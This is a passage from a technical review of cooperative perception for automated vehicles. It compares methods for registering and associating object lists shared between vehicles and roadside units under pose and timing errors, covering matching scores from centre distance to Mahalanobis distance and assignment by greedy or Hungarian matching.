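On the OPV2V test set, OptiMatch reached an AP@0.7 of 0.72 with 0.4 m of position noise and 0.68 with 1 m. Uncorrected late fusion reached 0.34 and 0.25 at the same noise levels, and a vehicle alone reached 0.60. With 2.5° of heading noise, OptiMatch still reached 0.70. Without any noise, the correction lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.76. A likely reason is that the estimated transform has its own rotation error, which was as large as 1° in one test even though the reported heading was exact. A receiver with good positioning may therefore do better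 without the correction.

*RoCo* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also alternates between matching objects and adjusting the vehicles' poses, and it needs no labelled training data. It was designed for systems that share features, but Sun and colleagues have since tested it on object lists from a real roadside unit.

### Matching by arrangement

The distances between the objects a sender detects do not depend on the sender's pose. If a sender reports a car, a van 12 m away from it and a cyclist 9 m away from both, the receiver can look for the same triangle in its own list, however wrong the sender's reported position is.

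Context-based matching (CBM), from *A Spatial Calibration Method for Robust Cooperative Perception*, describes each object by the positions of all the others in its list, measured from that object and relative to its heading. It compares the descriptions of every pair of objects across the two lists, first by the directions of the neighbours and then by their distances, and lists the neighbours that correspond. It then discards matches that only one pair's comparison supports, removes any object with several partners, and keeps the largest remaining set. Detectors often mistake the front of a car for its back, so the comparison treats opposite directions as equal.

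The paper tested CBM on SIND, about 420 minutes of drone recordings from a real intersection with traffic lights. It divided the road users in each frame between two imaginary vehicles, with some visible to both, then shifted one list by 3 m in each direction and rotated it by 5°. The share of co-visible objects affected the results more than detection noise did. ICP was highly sensitive to this share, probably because it settled in a local optimum, as in the queue.

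On OPV2V, with pose noise of 3 m and 5°, 90.6% of CBM's matches were correct on the main test set and 99.5% on a smaller one modelled on Culver City, compared with 46% to 78% for the three rival methods. With position noise of 3 m, late fusion reached an AP@0.7 of 0.689 with CBM and 0.265 without it. With exact poses, late fusion scored 0.703 with CBM and 0.805 without it, a larger loss than OptiMatch's. A robust variant of ICP, which gives less weight to pairs that fit badly, was as good as CBM or slightly better for noise up to 1.8 m, so comparing arrangements of objects helped only with larger errors.

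Lei, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Collaborative Perception without External Localization and Clock Devices*, ignore the reported poses. Their method, FreeAlign, treats each list as a graph, with objects as nodes and an edge between every two objects. A small neural network computes a description of each edge from the distances between objects. FreeAlign then starts from each possible match between an object in one list and an object in the other, adds further matches whose edges are similar in both graphs, and selects the common subgraph that scores best for similarity and size. It computes the relative pose from the matched objects in that subgraph.

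The search can also estimate the delay. The receiver compares the sender's graph with several of its own recent ones and picks the moment that fits best. It found the correct moment in 79% of cases on OPV2V and 66% on DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded with a real vehicle and real roadside units. The average timing error was 23 ms on OPV2V and 46 ms on DAIR-V2X. The estimate requires a changing scene, because a queue at a red light, for example, looks the same from one moment to the next.

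FreeAlign's average position error was 0.27 m on OPV2V and 0.32 m on DAIR-V2X. Its error exceeded 3 m in about 0.5% of cases on each dataset, while ICP's did so more than 90% of the time. When the search used one starting pair instead of several, this failure rate rose to 9.6% on DAIR-V2X. FreeAlign discards a message when the common subgraph is too small, so these rates may understate how often it fails.

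Ni, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Localized Collaborative Perception*, extend the idea by using earlier matches. Their method, CoBEVGlue, compares the sizes of objects and the distance, direction and relative heading between them. Each vehicle also tracks its objects and sends their tracking IDs. Once two entries have matched, the search in the next frame starts from that match, so it is less likely to settle on a similar arrangement of objects elsewhere.

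The resulting pose was used to fuse features, so the scores below are for intermediate fusion. The baseline is CoAlign, an existing system that corrects small errors in the reported poses it receives.

| AP@0.7 | OPV2V (simulated) | DAIR-V2X (real) | V2V4Real (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | 0.690 | 0.526 | 0.261 |
| CoAlign, dataset's poses | 0.912 | 0.604 | 0.417 |
| CoAlign, noise of 0.5 m and 0.5° | 0.878 | 0.575 | 0.336 |
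| CoBEVGlue, no reported poses | 0.909 | 0.582 | 0.431 |

Tracking made almost no difference on OPV2V, but it raised the score on V2V4Real from 0.379 to 0.431. Real detections appear and disappear more often than simulated ones, which would explain why earlier matches help more on V2V4Real.

### How often the conditions hold

All of these methods need enough co-visible objects in a distinctive arrangement, detected accurately and at the same moment. *V2I-Calib++* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful evidence on the first three conditions. Its method takes every possible pair of boxes, one from each list, and computes the rotation and shift that would align the two boxes. It applies this trial correction to the sender's whole list and counts how many boxes land close to a box in the other list. It uses these counts to choose the pairs, and as weights in a final least-squares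 fit to the corners of the matched boxes.

In a first test on simulated data with perfect boxes, the method still missed the true position by more than 1 m in 3.2% of cases, because different groups of objects happened to form similar arrangements. This probably happens more often on real streets with rows of parked cars.

On DAIR-V2X, the program's estimate was within 2 m of the reference in 68% of cases when it used the 25 largest hand-labelled boxes, 61% with the 15 largest, and 55% with the ten largest. Using all the boxes lowered the rate to 48%, because the lists then included traffic cones and other small objects, which look alike and are hard to measure accurately. With the 15 largest boxes from the PointPillars detector, the rate was 57%, so using a real detector reduced it less than going from 15 hand-labelled boxes to ten. The dataset's reference poses are wrong by about half a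 metre, so these rates may be slightly too low.

Qu and colleagues also tested methods that start from a reported pose, which succeeded less often as the error in that pose grew. VIPS, an earlier method that matches graphs of objects, was within 2 m in 89% of cases when the initial pose was exact, 39% when it was wrong by 1 m and 1°, and 8% when it was wrong by 2 m and 2°. CBM reached only 23%, 16% and 12% in the same three conditions. However, Qu and colleagues had to rewrite CBM because only part of its code was public, and they report that their version succeeds much less often than the original, so these figures are weak evidence about the original method.

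On the same dataset, V2I-Calib++ was wrong by more than 3 m in 17% of cases with its best labelled boxes and in 29% with detected ones, while Lei and colleagues report 0.46% for FreeAlign. FreeAlign discards some messages, which may explain part of the difference, and the receiver gets no help from those messages.

Estimates of how often two vehicles share enough objects vary. Ni and colleagues say that two co-visible objects are sufficient, and that 91.3% of the samples in DAIR-V2X and 94.2% of those in V2V4Real meet their requirements. In V2X-Seq, Sun and colleagues found no co-visible object in 38% of messages when they matched real detections. Even the hand-made labels contain no shared object in about 28% of messages. These figures come from different recordings, but a developer should not plan on the higher estimates of overlap.

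Detectors estimate the headings of boxes poorly. In *A Spatial Calibration Method for Robust Cooperative Perception*, most of PointPillars' heading errors on OPV2V were within 20°. CBM describes each object by its neighbours' positions relative to its heading, so a heading error of only 5° shifts a neighbour 30 m away by 2.6 m in the description. FreeAlign avoids this by using only distances, but loses information that could distinguish similar arrangements of objects.

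Timing errors can look exactly like pose errors. Suppose every co-visible car drives in the same direction at 50 km/h and the receiver fails to correct a delay of 100 ms. The sender's list then places all of these cars 1.4 m behind their true positions. Registration treats the offset as a pose error and shifts the whole list forward by 1.4 m. This corrects the cars' positions, but a waiting pedestrian whom only the sender can see ends up 1.4 m too far forward.

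### Tracking the shared error from message to message

All the methods so far work mainly from the current message, even though real pose errors persist from one message to the next. Sun and colleagues built *CoMET* to collect evidence over many messages. They tested it on V2X-Seq, letting the receiver use only messages recorded at least 0, 100, 200 or 400 ms earlier. The receiver placed the objects with the poses available while driving, which come from the car's own positioning and the roadside unit's stored calibration.

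These AP values are in per cent, so one point is 0.01 on the scale used so far. Late fusion raised AP@0.7 from 62.15 for the car's own detector to 63.18, a gain of only 1.0 point. V2X-Seq also supplies a corrective shift for each message, but the shift depends on annotations that a car on the road would not have. With these shifts, late fusion scored 69.52, a gain of 7.4 points over the car's own detector. Most of the lost benefit therefore came from a single shift shared by all the objects in a message. This shift drifted slowly over each recording.

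Messages contained three co-visible objects on average, or 4.8 excluding messages with none. *CoMET* finds these objects by using the Hungarian algorithm to pair the two lists so that the total distance is smallest. It keeps a pair only if the objects are each other's nearest neighbours and no more than 2.5 m apart. The average difference between the paired positions, *z*, is used as the measurement of the shared shift for that message.

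A Kalman filter then combines the measurements over time. It stores the current estimate of the shift and its variance *p*, and for each new message with *n* pairs it computes

p⁻ = p + q²

k = p⁻ / (p⁻ + r²/n)

new estimate = old estimate + k (z − old estimate)

new p = (1 − k) p⁻

Here *q* is how far the shift may drift between messages, usually 0.05 m, and *r* is the noise of a single pair, 0.6 m. The filter starts with an estimate of zero and a variance of 1 m². Suppose the first message has four pairs, which put the received objects 0.8 m too far back on average. Then *k* is 0.92, the estimate becomes 0.73 m and its standard deviation is 0.29 m. If the next ten messages have no co-visible objects, the estimate stays at 0.73 m and its standard deviation grows to 0.33 m. If the message after that has one pair that differs by 1.2 m, *k* is 0.23 and the estimate rises to 0.84 m. With steady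 traffic, the filter averages over roughly the last second.

The receiver adds the estimate to every received position, including the positions of objects it cannot see and those in messages without any matches. It then ranks the boxes, putting its own confident detections first and using a small trained network to order the rest. Sun and colleagues used the same ranking for three of the earlier methods, so the table compares only how well each method registers the lists.

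| AP@0.7 on V2X-Seq, in per cent | No delay | 400 ms | Mean of all four delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 62.15 | 62.15 | 62.15 |
| Late fusion, poses available while driving | 63.21 | 63.18 | 63.18 |
| FreeAlign | 64.09 | 63.18 | 63.49 |
| CBM | 65.26 | 63.21 | 64.06 |
| RoCo | 65.49 | 63.84 | 64.36 |
| *CoMET* | 67.37 | 65.72 | 66.63 |
| Late fusion, dataset's corrective shifts | 70.59 | 68.33 | 69.52 |

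*CoMET* recovered 54% of the score lost to inaccurate poses. It also beat the best intermediate fusion system in the study, which scored 62.96, and improved late fusion by 2.2 to 3.5 points with each of the five detectors tested.

Most of this gain comes from averaging the differences in the current message, not from tracking. Sun and colleagues scored 66.06 with that average alone, and the filter added 0.57 points, or 1.38 on a second set of recordings. Smoothing the output of the other three methods over time changed their scores by at most 0.4 points. The plain average probably works better because the reported poses in V2X-Seq are usually wrong by no more than a metre or two. Matching by distance is then safe, and a method that ignores the reported poses or estimates a rotation from three objects adds errors of its own. Sun and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the other methods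 fail badly when few objects are co-visible.

The filter makes large errors rarer. With a 400 ms delay, the single-message estimate was wrong by more than 1 m in 9% of the messages that had co-visible objects, compared with 2% for the tracked estimate. In simulation on OPV2V, the benefit depended on how persistent the error was. For an error fitted to the real recordings, *CoMET* raised AP@0.7 from 73.2 to 82.1, close to the 85.1 that exact poses would give. For independent noise in every frame, it raised the score only from 80.5 to 81.1.

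*CoMET* estimates no rotation, and it cannot start if the shift exceeds its 2.5 m gate. Sun and colleagues write that it can follow an error that grows after tracking has begun. But their algorithm matches the positions before correcting them, so any shift beyond 2.5 m should leave it without correct pairs. In the queue with the 4 m error, the nearest wrong car is 3 m away, so *CoMET* would find no pairs and leave the list unchanged. With an error of 5 m, the wrong cars would be only 2 m away, and *CoMET* would align the list with them.

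Turning may also cause errors, because the filter stores the shift in the receiver's own coordinates. If the receiving car's position estimate is 1 m too far east, the error is sideways when the car faces north and lengthwise when it faces east. During a five-second 90° turn, a filter with a memory of about a second would lag by roughly 0.3 m. The evidence from real roads also comes from a single dataset, which Sun and colleagues replayed offline. Its roadside units are fixed, whereas with two moving cars both poses drift and both headings can be wrong.

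### Errors in the benchmark itself

Sun and colleagues also checked the corrective shifts that V2X-Seq supplies and found that the shift is exactly zero in 28% of the validation messages. None of these messages contains an object that appears in the labels of both the car and the roadside unit, so zero evidently means that no estimate was possible.

The other shifts take only 25 different values along each axis, between −1.10 and +0.66 m, and seem to come from a search over a fixed list of candidates. In 45% of the messages with a non-zero shift, the shift along at least one axis is at the end of the list, and the real displacement is often larger. For example, where the lengthwise shift is −1.10 m, the shared objects are typically displaced by −1.37 m.

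These defects affect the scores because the dataset uses the same shifts to place its true boxes. For an object that only the roadside unit sees, the dataset adds the shift to the unit's label. If the shift is a placeholder zero, the dataset's box stays in the uncorrected position, and a method that moves the object to its actual position loses points. On such messages, *CoMET* scored 3.4 points below uncorrected late fusion. When Sun and colleagues re-estimated the missing shifts from the rest of each recording, *CoMET*'s overall advantage over that baseline grew from 3.45 to about 4 points.

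The 7.4-point gain from the dataset's shifts needs the same caution, because those shifts place both the received boxes and many of the true boxes. The two therefore agree even where a shift is wrong. The gain measures agreement with the dataset's labels, and the gain from perfect registration on the road could be larger or smaller.

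## Scoring a pair of detections: distance, overlap and uncertainty

Registration usually leaves some error between the two lists. The receiver scores how well each pair of entries agrees and accepts only pairs whose score passes the gate. The examples below reuse the two cases on the straight road, with the sender's heading wrong by 1°. This error shifts everything the sender reports at 50 m sideways by 0.87 m.

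### Centre distance

The simplest score is the distance between the two reported positions:

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

A distance score uses only the positions of the two detections and ignores their size, heading and uncertainty. Mohammadisarab and colleagues match their detection lists by distance, although their simulated messages also carry covariances. A common gate is 3 m. *A Late Collaborative Perception Framework for 3D Multi-Object and Multi-Source Association* (Fadili, Ghaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that two published late-fusion methods use this gate, one from the DAIR-V2X dataset and one from the roadside system InfraDet3D.

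Matching by centre distance can select a clearly wrong box over a plausible one. Suppose the receiver sees a car, and the sender's list has a correct box 0.8 m further along the road and a false one 0.5 m away that lies across the lane. Centre distance selects the false box because it is closer, whereas IoU gives the correct box a higher score, 0.70 against 0.25. *SimpleTrack* (2021) describes the same failure of centre distance in tracking, where a program matches each new detection to the predicted position of an object it is already tracking.

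### Overlap

Consider two boxes of equal size and direction, with one displaced by s along a side of length L. If the other side is W, the boxes overlap in an area of (L − s)W. Together they cover 2LW − (L − s)W, which is (L + s)W. The width cancels, and

IoU = (L − s)/(L + s)

The IoU falls to 0.5 when s = L/3 and to 0 when s = L. For an IoU gate t, the largest shift that passes is L(1 − t)/(1 + t).

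| Object and direction of shift | Side | Largest shift at IoU 0.7 | At IoU 0.5 | At IoU 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, along | 12 m | 2.1 m | 4.0 m | 6.5 m |
| Car, along | 4.5 m | 0.79 m | 1.5 m | 2.4 m |
| Car, across | 1.8 m | 0.32 m | 0.6 m | 0.97 m |
| Pedestrian | 0.6 m | 0.11 m | 0.2 m | 0.32 m |

A car box that is 1 m too far forward has an IoU of 0.64 with the true box, and so does one that is 0.4 m too far to the side. A box with both errors has an IoU of 0.43, so it fails a 0.5 gate that a box with either error alone would pass.

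*Argoverse* (2019), a dataset paper, states that tracking a pedestrian with the same IoU as a bus would take orders of magnitude more precision. The factor is smaller by the formula, 20 along a 12 m bus and about 4 across it, but still large enough to make a single IoU gate unfair. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a widely used driving dataset, compared camera-based detectors using IoU thresholds of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and bicycles. The detectors scored 0 on pedestrians and bicycles, so the test could not rank them on those classes. The benchmark therefore counts a detection as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, and averages the results over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m.

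Sparse data is a second reason to avoid IoU. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) uses the nuScenes rule and notes that lidar points are often too sparse to estimate an object's extent exactly. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) calls IoU unstable for objects only partly visible to a low-mounted sensor.

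A strong advantage of IoU is that a large overlap between accurate boxes is good evidence that they describe one object, since two solid objects cannot stand on the same ground. In *Cooperative Perception for 3D Object Detection in Driving Scenarios using Infrastructure Sensors*, Arnold, Dianati and colleagues (2019) fused object lists from simulated roadside sensors using non-maximum suppression with an IoU threshold, and found that it removed the duplicates. Their sensors were fixed and accurately calibrated, so the boxes had almost no common-mode error.

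With pedestrians, an IoU gate more often fails by rejecting true matches than by accepting false ones. Upganlawar (2026), in *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*, trained a detector for a roadside lidar and blamed a single IoU threshold of 0.3 for deleting real people who stood close together, but the evidence for this is weak. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for pedestrians reportedly lifted the average score over three classes from 0.075 to 0.430. The final pedestrian score was only 0.19, which adds 0.06 to a three-class average, so most of the rise must have another cause. When Upganlawar later put the threshold back to 0.3, the pedestrian score fell by just 0.003. The geometry also counts against the claim, since two people with 0.7 m boxes reach an IoU of 0.3 only if their centres are within 0.38 m of each other.

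### Two gates on the same road

In case 1, both vehicles see car P and the pedestrian. The 0.87 m shift reduces the IoU to 0.35 between the two boxes for P and to 0 between the two boxes for the pedestrian. An IoU gate of 0.5 rejects both true matches, so the receiver records P and the pedestrian twice each. Lowering the gate to 0.3 would accept the match for the car but not the one for the pedestrian. A 3 m distance gate accepts both.

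In case 2, the receiver sees only P and the sender sees only Q, which is in the next lane. If the shift is towards P, Q appears 2.63 m from P instead of 3.5 m. The 3 m gate accepts the pair, and one of the two cars disappears from the fused list. An IoU gate rejects the pair because the boxes don't touch. A shift of 0.5 m is enough to cause this false match with the 3 m gate, compared with 2.9 m for an IoU gate of 0.5.

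A distance gate of 2 m gives the right answer in both cases, so it is tempting to adopt it everywhere. Whether that works depends on how far apart the objects are. Suppose two similar objects stand a distance D apart and the sender's list is shifted by s. The true pairs are then s apart, and a false pair can be as close as D − s. A gate g accepts the true pairs and rejects the false one only if

s ≤ g < D − s

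No such gate exists once s reaches D/2.

| Neighbouring objects | Distance between centres | Shift at which every distance gate fails | Shift at which IoU falls below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians side by side | 0.8 m | 0.4 m | 0.2 m |
| Cars in adjacent parking bays | 2.5 m | 1.25 m | 0.6 m |
| Cars in adjacent lanes | 3.5 m | 1.75 m | 0.6 m |
| Cars in a queue | 7 m | 3.5 m | 1.5 m |

The 2 m gate that worked for P and Q would accept the wrong pedestrian even with exact poses. For a queue it would be needlessly tight, rejecting true matches after a 2 m shift when a wider gate could tolerate 3 m. Setting a gate for each class helps but doesn't solve the problem, since cars are 2.5 m apart in a car park and 7 m apart at a traffic light. In *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm for Multi-Source Bird's Eye View*, Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues (2025) blame fixed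 gates for rejecting true matches of small objects and noisy detections.

### Overlap scores for boxes that don't touch

IoU is 0 for boxes that are 1 cm apart and for boxes that are 100 m apart. Generalised IoU (GIoU) adds a penalty for the empty space between them:

GIoU = IoU − (C − U)/C

U is the area that the two boxes cover together, and C is the area of the smallest convex shape that encloses both. For equal boxes shifted by s along a side of length L, GIoU is (L − s)/(L + s), the same as IoU while the boxes overlap. Once they separate, GIoU falls below zero while IoU stays at zero.

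*SimpleTrack* accepts pairs of every class with a GIoU above −0.5, and found that this improved tracking on two large datasets. Under the formula, −0.5 corresponds to s = 3L, which is 5.4 m across a car, 13.5 m along it and 1.8 m for a pedestrian. A tracker that follows objects from moment to moment can use such a loose gate because a close true match is usually available. The gate is far too loose for matching between two vehicles, which may see different objects. P and Q have a GIoU of −0.32 even when the poses are exact, so the gate would let them merge.

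The 0.87 m shift also shows that a different threshold would not help. The pedestrian's true match in case 1 has a GIoU of −0.184 and the false match of P and Q in case 2 has −0.187, which are too close for any gate to separate in practice.

Distance-IoU, another variant, subtracts from the IoU the squared distance between the centres divided by the squared diagonal of the smallest enclosing box. *Multi-Ship Tracking by Robust Similarity metric* (2023) gives both formulas as scores for tracking ships. On this road, distance-IoU ranks the pairs in the wrong order, scoring the pedestrian's true match at −0.30 and P and Q at −0.17. Both variants measure the gap relative to the size of the boxes, so a gap of 0.27 m between two small boxes counts about as much as a gap of 0.83 m between two large ones.

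### Distance in units of uncertainty

A difference of 0.87 m means little if the positions are uncertain by 1 m, and a great deal if they are uncertain by 0.1 m. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring the difference in standard deviations:

d_M = √(δᵀ S⁻¹ δ)

Here δ is the difference between the two positions and S is its covariance. If uncertainty is the same in every direction, d_M is the distance divided by the standard deviation. Otherwise the gate is an ellipse, which is useful on roads because cars have more room ahead and behind than to the side.

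The receiver has to include every source of error in S:

S = Σ₁ + R Σ₂ Rᵀ + T

Σ₁ is the covariance of the receiver's detection, and Σ₂ is the covariance of the sender's detection, which the rotation R converts to the receiver's coordinates. T is the uncertainty of the registration. It includes heading uncertainty, which causes a position error across the line of sight that grows in proportion to the object's distance. The sum assumes that the three errors are independent.

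If the errors are normal and S is right, the gate also follows from the theory. In two dimensions, the distance between a true pair exceeds g with probability exp(−g²/2). Setting this to 5% gives g = 2.45, the square root of 5.99, which is the 95% value in chi-square tables for two degrees of freedom. *FusionSORT* (Baisa, 2025) takes its gate for tracking objects in video from the chi-square table.

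If each vehicle's detections on the road have a standard deviation of 0.2 m in each direction, the difference between two vehicles' detections has a standard deviation of 0.28 m. If the receiver also includes a heading uncertainty of 1°, the sideways standard deviation grows to 0.92 m. The table shows the scores with and without the heading uncertainty, alongside the earlier scores.

| Pair | Correct decision | Centre distance (gate 3 m) | IoU (gate 0.5) | GIoU (gate −0.5) | d_M without heading uncertainty (gate 2.45) | d_M with heading uncertainty (gate 2.45) |
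|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car P, case 1 | Accept | 0.87 m, accept | 0.35, reject | 0.35, accept | 3.1, reject | 0.95, accept |
| Pedestrian, case 1 | Accept | 0.87 m, accept | 0, reject | −0.18, accept | 3.1, reject | 0.95, accept |
| P and Q, case 2 | Reject | 2.63 m, accept | 0, reject | −0.19, accept | 9.3, reject | 2.9, reject |

With a complete covariance, the Mahalanobis gate classifies all three pairs correctly. When the covariance includes only detection noise, the gate rejects both true matches, as the IoU gate did.

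Understated covariances are likely in practice. If the real errors are k times as large as the covariance implies, a gate meant to reject 5% of true matches rejects a fraction 0.05^(1/k²) of them, which is 47% for k = 2 and 72% for k = 3. A sender can easily report its detector's noise but leave out its own pose error, and the Volkswagens that Bauder and colleagues measured did not transmit a position accuracy. According to Fadili and colleagues, detectors seldom supply full covariances, so developers approximate them from confidence scores or sensor models.

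Overstating the uncertainty causes the opposite error. With a heading uncertainty of 2° in the example, the gate stretches 4.3 m sideways and accepts cars in adjacent lanes even when the poses are exact. The wide gate may accurately reflect the receiver's information, which isn't enough to tell the lanes apart, but the receiver still shouldn't merge the cars.

A vague detection also tends to have a small Mahalanobis distance to other detections, because the distance is scaled by the uncertainty. Suppose one entry is 3 m away with a standard deviation of 3 m in each direction, and another is 0.5 m away with a standard deviation of 0.25 m. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 2, so the vague entry is chosen. A likelihood score corrects this by adding the logarithm of the determinant of S to d_M². The totals are then 5.4 for the vague entry and −1.5 for the precise one, so the precise entry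 is chosen because its total is lower.

Evidence from single-vehicle tracking is mixed, and differences in the quality of the covariances seem to explain much of the disagreement. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) found that Mahalanobis distance beat IoU on nuScenes, especially for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, whose boxes often don't overlap even when they are close. Covariances estimated from data worked better than hand-picked ones. The benchmark matches by centre distance, which may have favoured Mahalanobis distance. In *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024), Mahalanobis distance did worse than IoU on almost every measure, because tracks often picked up a false detection when the detector missed the real object. That detector supplied no uncertainties, so the tracker used fixed values. Even with these, the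 likelihood score beat plain Mahalanobis distance in many cases.

Cooperative systems differ in how much information about uncertainty they use. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) combines the predicted covariance of each track with a fixed covariance for each type of sensor. In *Enhancing Track Management Systems with Vehicle-To-Vehicle Enabled Sensor Fusion* (2024), Billington, Gwash and colleagues match the positions that other vehicles broadcast about themselves to the receiver's own tracks, using one covariance and one threshold for every pair. With a fixed covariance, the score is a rescaled centre distance, and the elliptical gate is the same for a car at 10 m as for one at 100 m. This score takes little computation, however, and *Data Association Between Perception and V2V Communication Sensors* (2021) uses Mahalanobis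 distance partly because it takes less computation than the alternatives.

Scoring each pair separately cannot reveal errors that contradict each other, even with an accurate covariance. If the sender's P lies 0.9 m to the left of the receiver's and its pedestrian 0.9 m to the right, both pairs pass the gate in the last column of the table. A heading error could not cause both offsets, because it would shift both objects in the same direction.

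### Combining position, size and heading

Combined scores add several comparisons together, so that one can make up for another's weakness. The example with the fullest formulas is the combined score-based association (CSBA-3D) of Fadili and colleagues. It has three parts, each equal to 1 for a perfect match:

centre score = 1 − d_M/λ

size score = exp(−z²/2)

heading score = (1 + cos(θ₁/σ₁ − θ₂/σ₂))/2

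λ is a scale that the user chooses. For the size score, the program divides one box's volume by the other's and computes z, the number of standard deviations by which the ratio differs from 1. It does the same with the inverse ratio and keeps the smaller z. In the heading score, θ₁ and θ₂ are the headings and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. The cost of a pair is 0.5 (1 − centre score) + 0.2 (1 − size score) + 0.3 (1 − heading score), and a standard assignment algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.

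The heading formula as printed wrongly divides each heading by its uncertainty before taking the cosine. Two identical headings of 90° with standard deviations of 5° and 10° therefore become 18 and 9 radians and score 0.04 instead of 1, while two cars whose headings differ by 31°, each with a standard deviation of 5°, score almost 1. Comparing the headings directly, as (1 + cos(θ₁ − θ₂))/2, avoids both errors.

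The corrected formula can still choose the wrong match when a detector mistakes the back of a car for its front. Suppose the receiver sees only P, while the sender reports P and Q, both shifted 1 m to the right, and reverses P's heading. With a combined standard deviation of 1 m and λ = 3, the true match scores 0.17 for position and 0.30 for heading, 0.47 in total. The sender's Q is 2.5 m from the receiver's P and has the right heading, so it scores 0.42. The lower score is chosen, so the receiver's P is matched with Q.

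A heading error of 180° doesn't affect centre distance or IoU, because a rectangle turned by 180° is the same rectangle. Doubling the angle inside the cosine also removes the error's effect on a combined score, because opposite directions then count as equal, as they do in CBM. *nuScenes* measures the heading of road barriers over 180° for a similar reason. The drawback for cars is that heading no longer distinguishes a car from one coming the other way. If the message includes velocities, they can still distinguish the two cars unless both are stationary.

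A weighted sum also lets a good position outweigh an impossible size. The size score of a car paired with a pedestrian is practically 0, but that adds only 0.2 to the cost. In case 1, if the shift is to the right, the sender's P lands 1.63 m from the receiver's pedestrian, well inside a 3 m gate. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriFuse*, prevent such matches with a rule instead of a weight. Their system combines lists from a vehicle and a roadside unit and uses a vision-language model to settle conflicts between the boxes. Before that, it associates the boxes with the cost

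λ₁ (1 − IoU) + λ₂ min(d/R₁, 1) + λ₃ min(d′/R₂, 1)

where d is the centre distance, d′ is the distance between the positions predicted from each object's earlier motion, R₁ and R₂ are distances at which the terms reach their caps, and the λs are weights. Pairs of incompatible classes, or outside a spatial gate, have infinite cost. The distance term keeps the pedestrian's true match possible when its IoU is 0. If an object has no history, the program drops the motion term and rescales the other weights.

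Rules that compare object classes depend on how accurately each detector labels objects. Upganlawar found that the detector located trucks but systematically labelled them as ordinary vehicles. If the other vehicle's detector labelled them correctly, a rule that required identical classes would reject all of these true matches. Lin and colleagues use a table of compatible classes, which can allow for such mislabelling.

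The algorithm that Fadili and colleagues list for CSBA-3D has no gate, so it pairs every object in the shorter list with something. In case 2 it would merge P and Q however far apart they were. Their tests could not expose this because both simulated vehicles detected every object, so every object had a true partner. CSBA-3D's precision of 1.00 at every noise level is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in traffic where each vehicle misses some of what the other sees. They list missed detections as future work.

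### A truck seen from both ends

Long vehicles are hard to match with any of these scores. A lidar measures only the sides that face it, so, as Upganlawar notes, the middle of the visible points lies well away from the vehicle's true centre. Suppose a 12 m truck stands between the two vehicles. The receiver detects the front 4 m and the sender the rear 5 m, and each fits a box to the part it detects. The box centres are 7.5 m apart and the IoU is 0, even with perfect registration. A 3 m gate rejects the match and leaves two short vehicles in place of one long one.

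A distance gate of 8 m for large vehicles would accept the match, but it would also accept the next car in a queue. GIoU does no better, because detections of the two ends of the truck score −0.25, which is lower than the −0.22 for two different cars 7 m apart in a queue.

If the receiver sees the whole 12 m truck and the sender sees only the rear 5 m, the smaller box lies inside the larger one. The IoU is 5/12, or 0.42, wherever the smaller box sits along the truck. GIoU is the same because there is no empty space to penalise. *Distance-IoU Loss* (2019) identified this weakness and proposed adding the distance between the centres. That distance is 3.5 m here, so a 3 m gate rejects the match. An IoU gate of 0.5 also rejects it, but a gate of 0.3 accepts it.

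Good detectors reduce the problem by estimating the full length from the visible part. An error in the estimated length shifts the centre by half as much, and the two centre errors add when the vehicles see opposite ends. If each detector estimates 9 m for the 12 m truck, the centres are 3 m apart and the IoU is 0.5, at the limit of both common gates. Such length errors do occur. When Upganlawar rescaled the predicted truck lengths to match real examples, the AP for trucks at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 0.41 to 0.53.

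## Matching whole lists from two or more vehicles

If the receiver's list has 20 entries and the sender's has 15, there are 300 possible pairs, each with its own score. The receiver has to choose a set of pairs in which no entry appears twice. It can't give every entry its best-scoring partner, because two pedestrians in one list may have the same best-scoring partner in the other.

### Two pedestrians on a line

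Suppose the receiver correctly places two pedestrians at 0 and 2 m on a line. A common-mode error of 1.2 m shifts the sender's list, so the sender places them at 1.2 and 3.2 m. The gate is 3 m.

| Distance | Sender's entry at 1.2 m | Sender's entry at 3.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's entry at 0 m | 1.2 m (true pair) | 3.2 m |
| Receiver's entry at 2 m | 0.8 m | 1.2 m (true pair) |

Greedy matching accepts the closest pair, removes both entries and repeats. Here it first accepts the 0.8 m pair, which is wrong. The two remaining entries are 3.2 m apart, outside the gate, so they stay unmatched and the receiver's list contains three pedestrians.

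Optimal assignment minimises the total cost of the whole set. The two true pairs have a total cost of 2.4 m. The greedy solution has a cost of 0.8 m plus a penalty for each of its two unmatched entries. With a penalty of 1.5 m per entry, its total is 3.8 m, so optimal assignment selects the true pairs and finds two pedestrians. If the penalty is below 0.8 m per entry, even optimal assignment returns three pedestrians.

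The usual way to find the optimum is the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. It works by subtracting the same number from every entry in a row or column of the cost table, which doesn't change which assignment has the lowest total. In the example, subtracting 1.2 from the first row, 0.8 from the second row and 0.4 from the second column leaves zeros at both true pairs and no negative numbers, so no other assignment can have a lower total. Larger tables need more rounds of subtraction.

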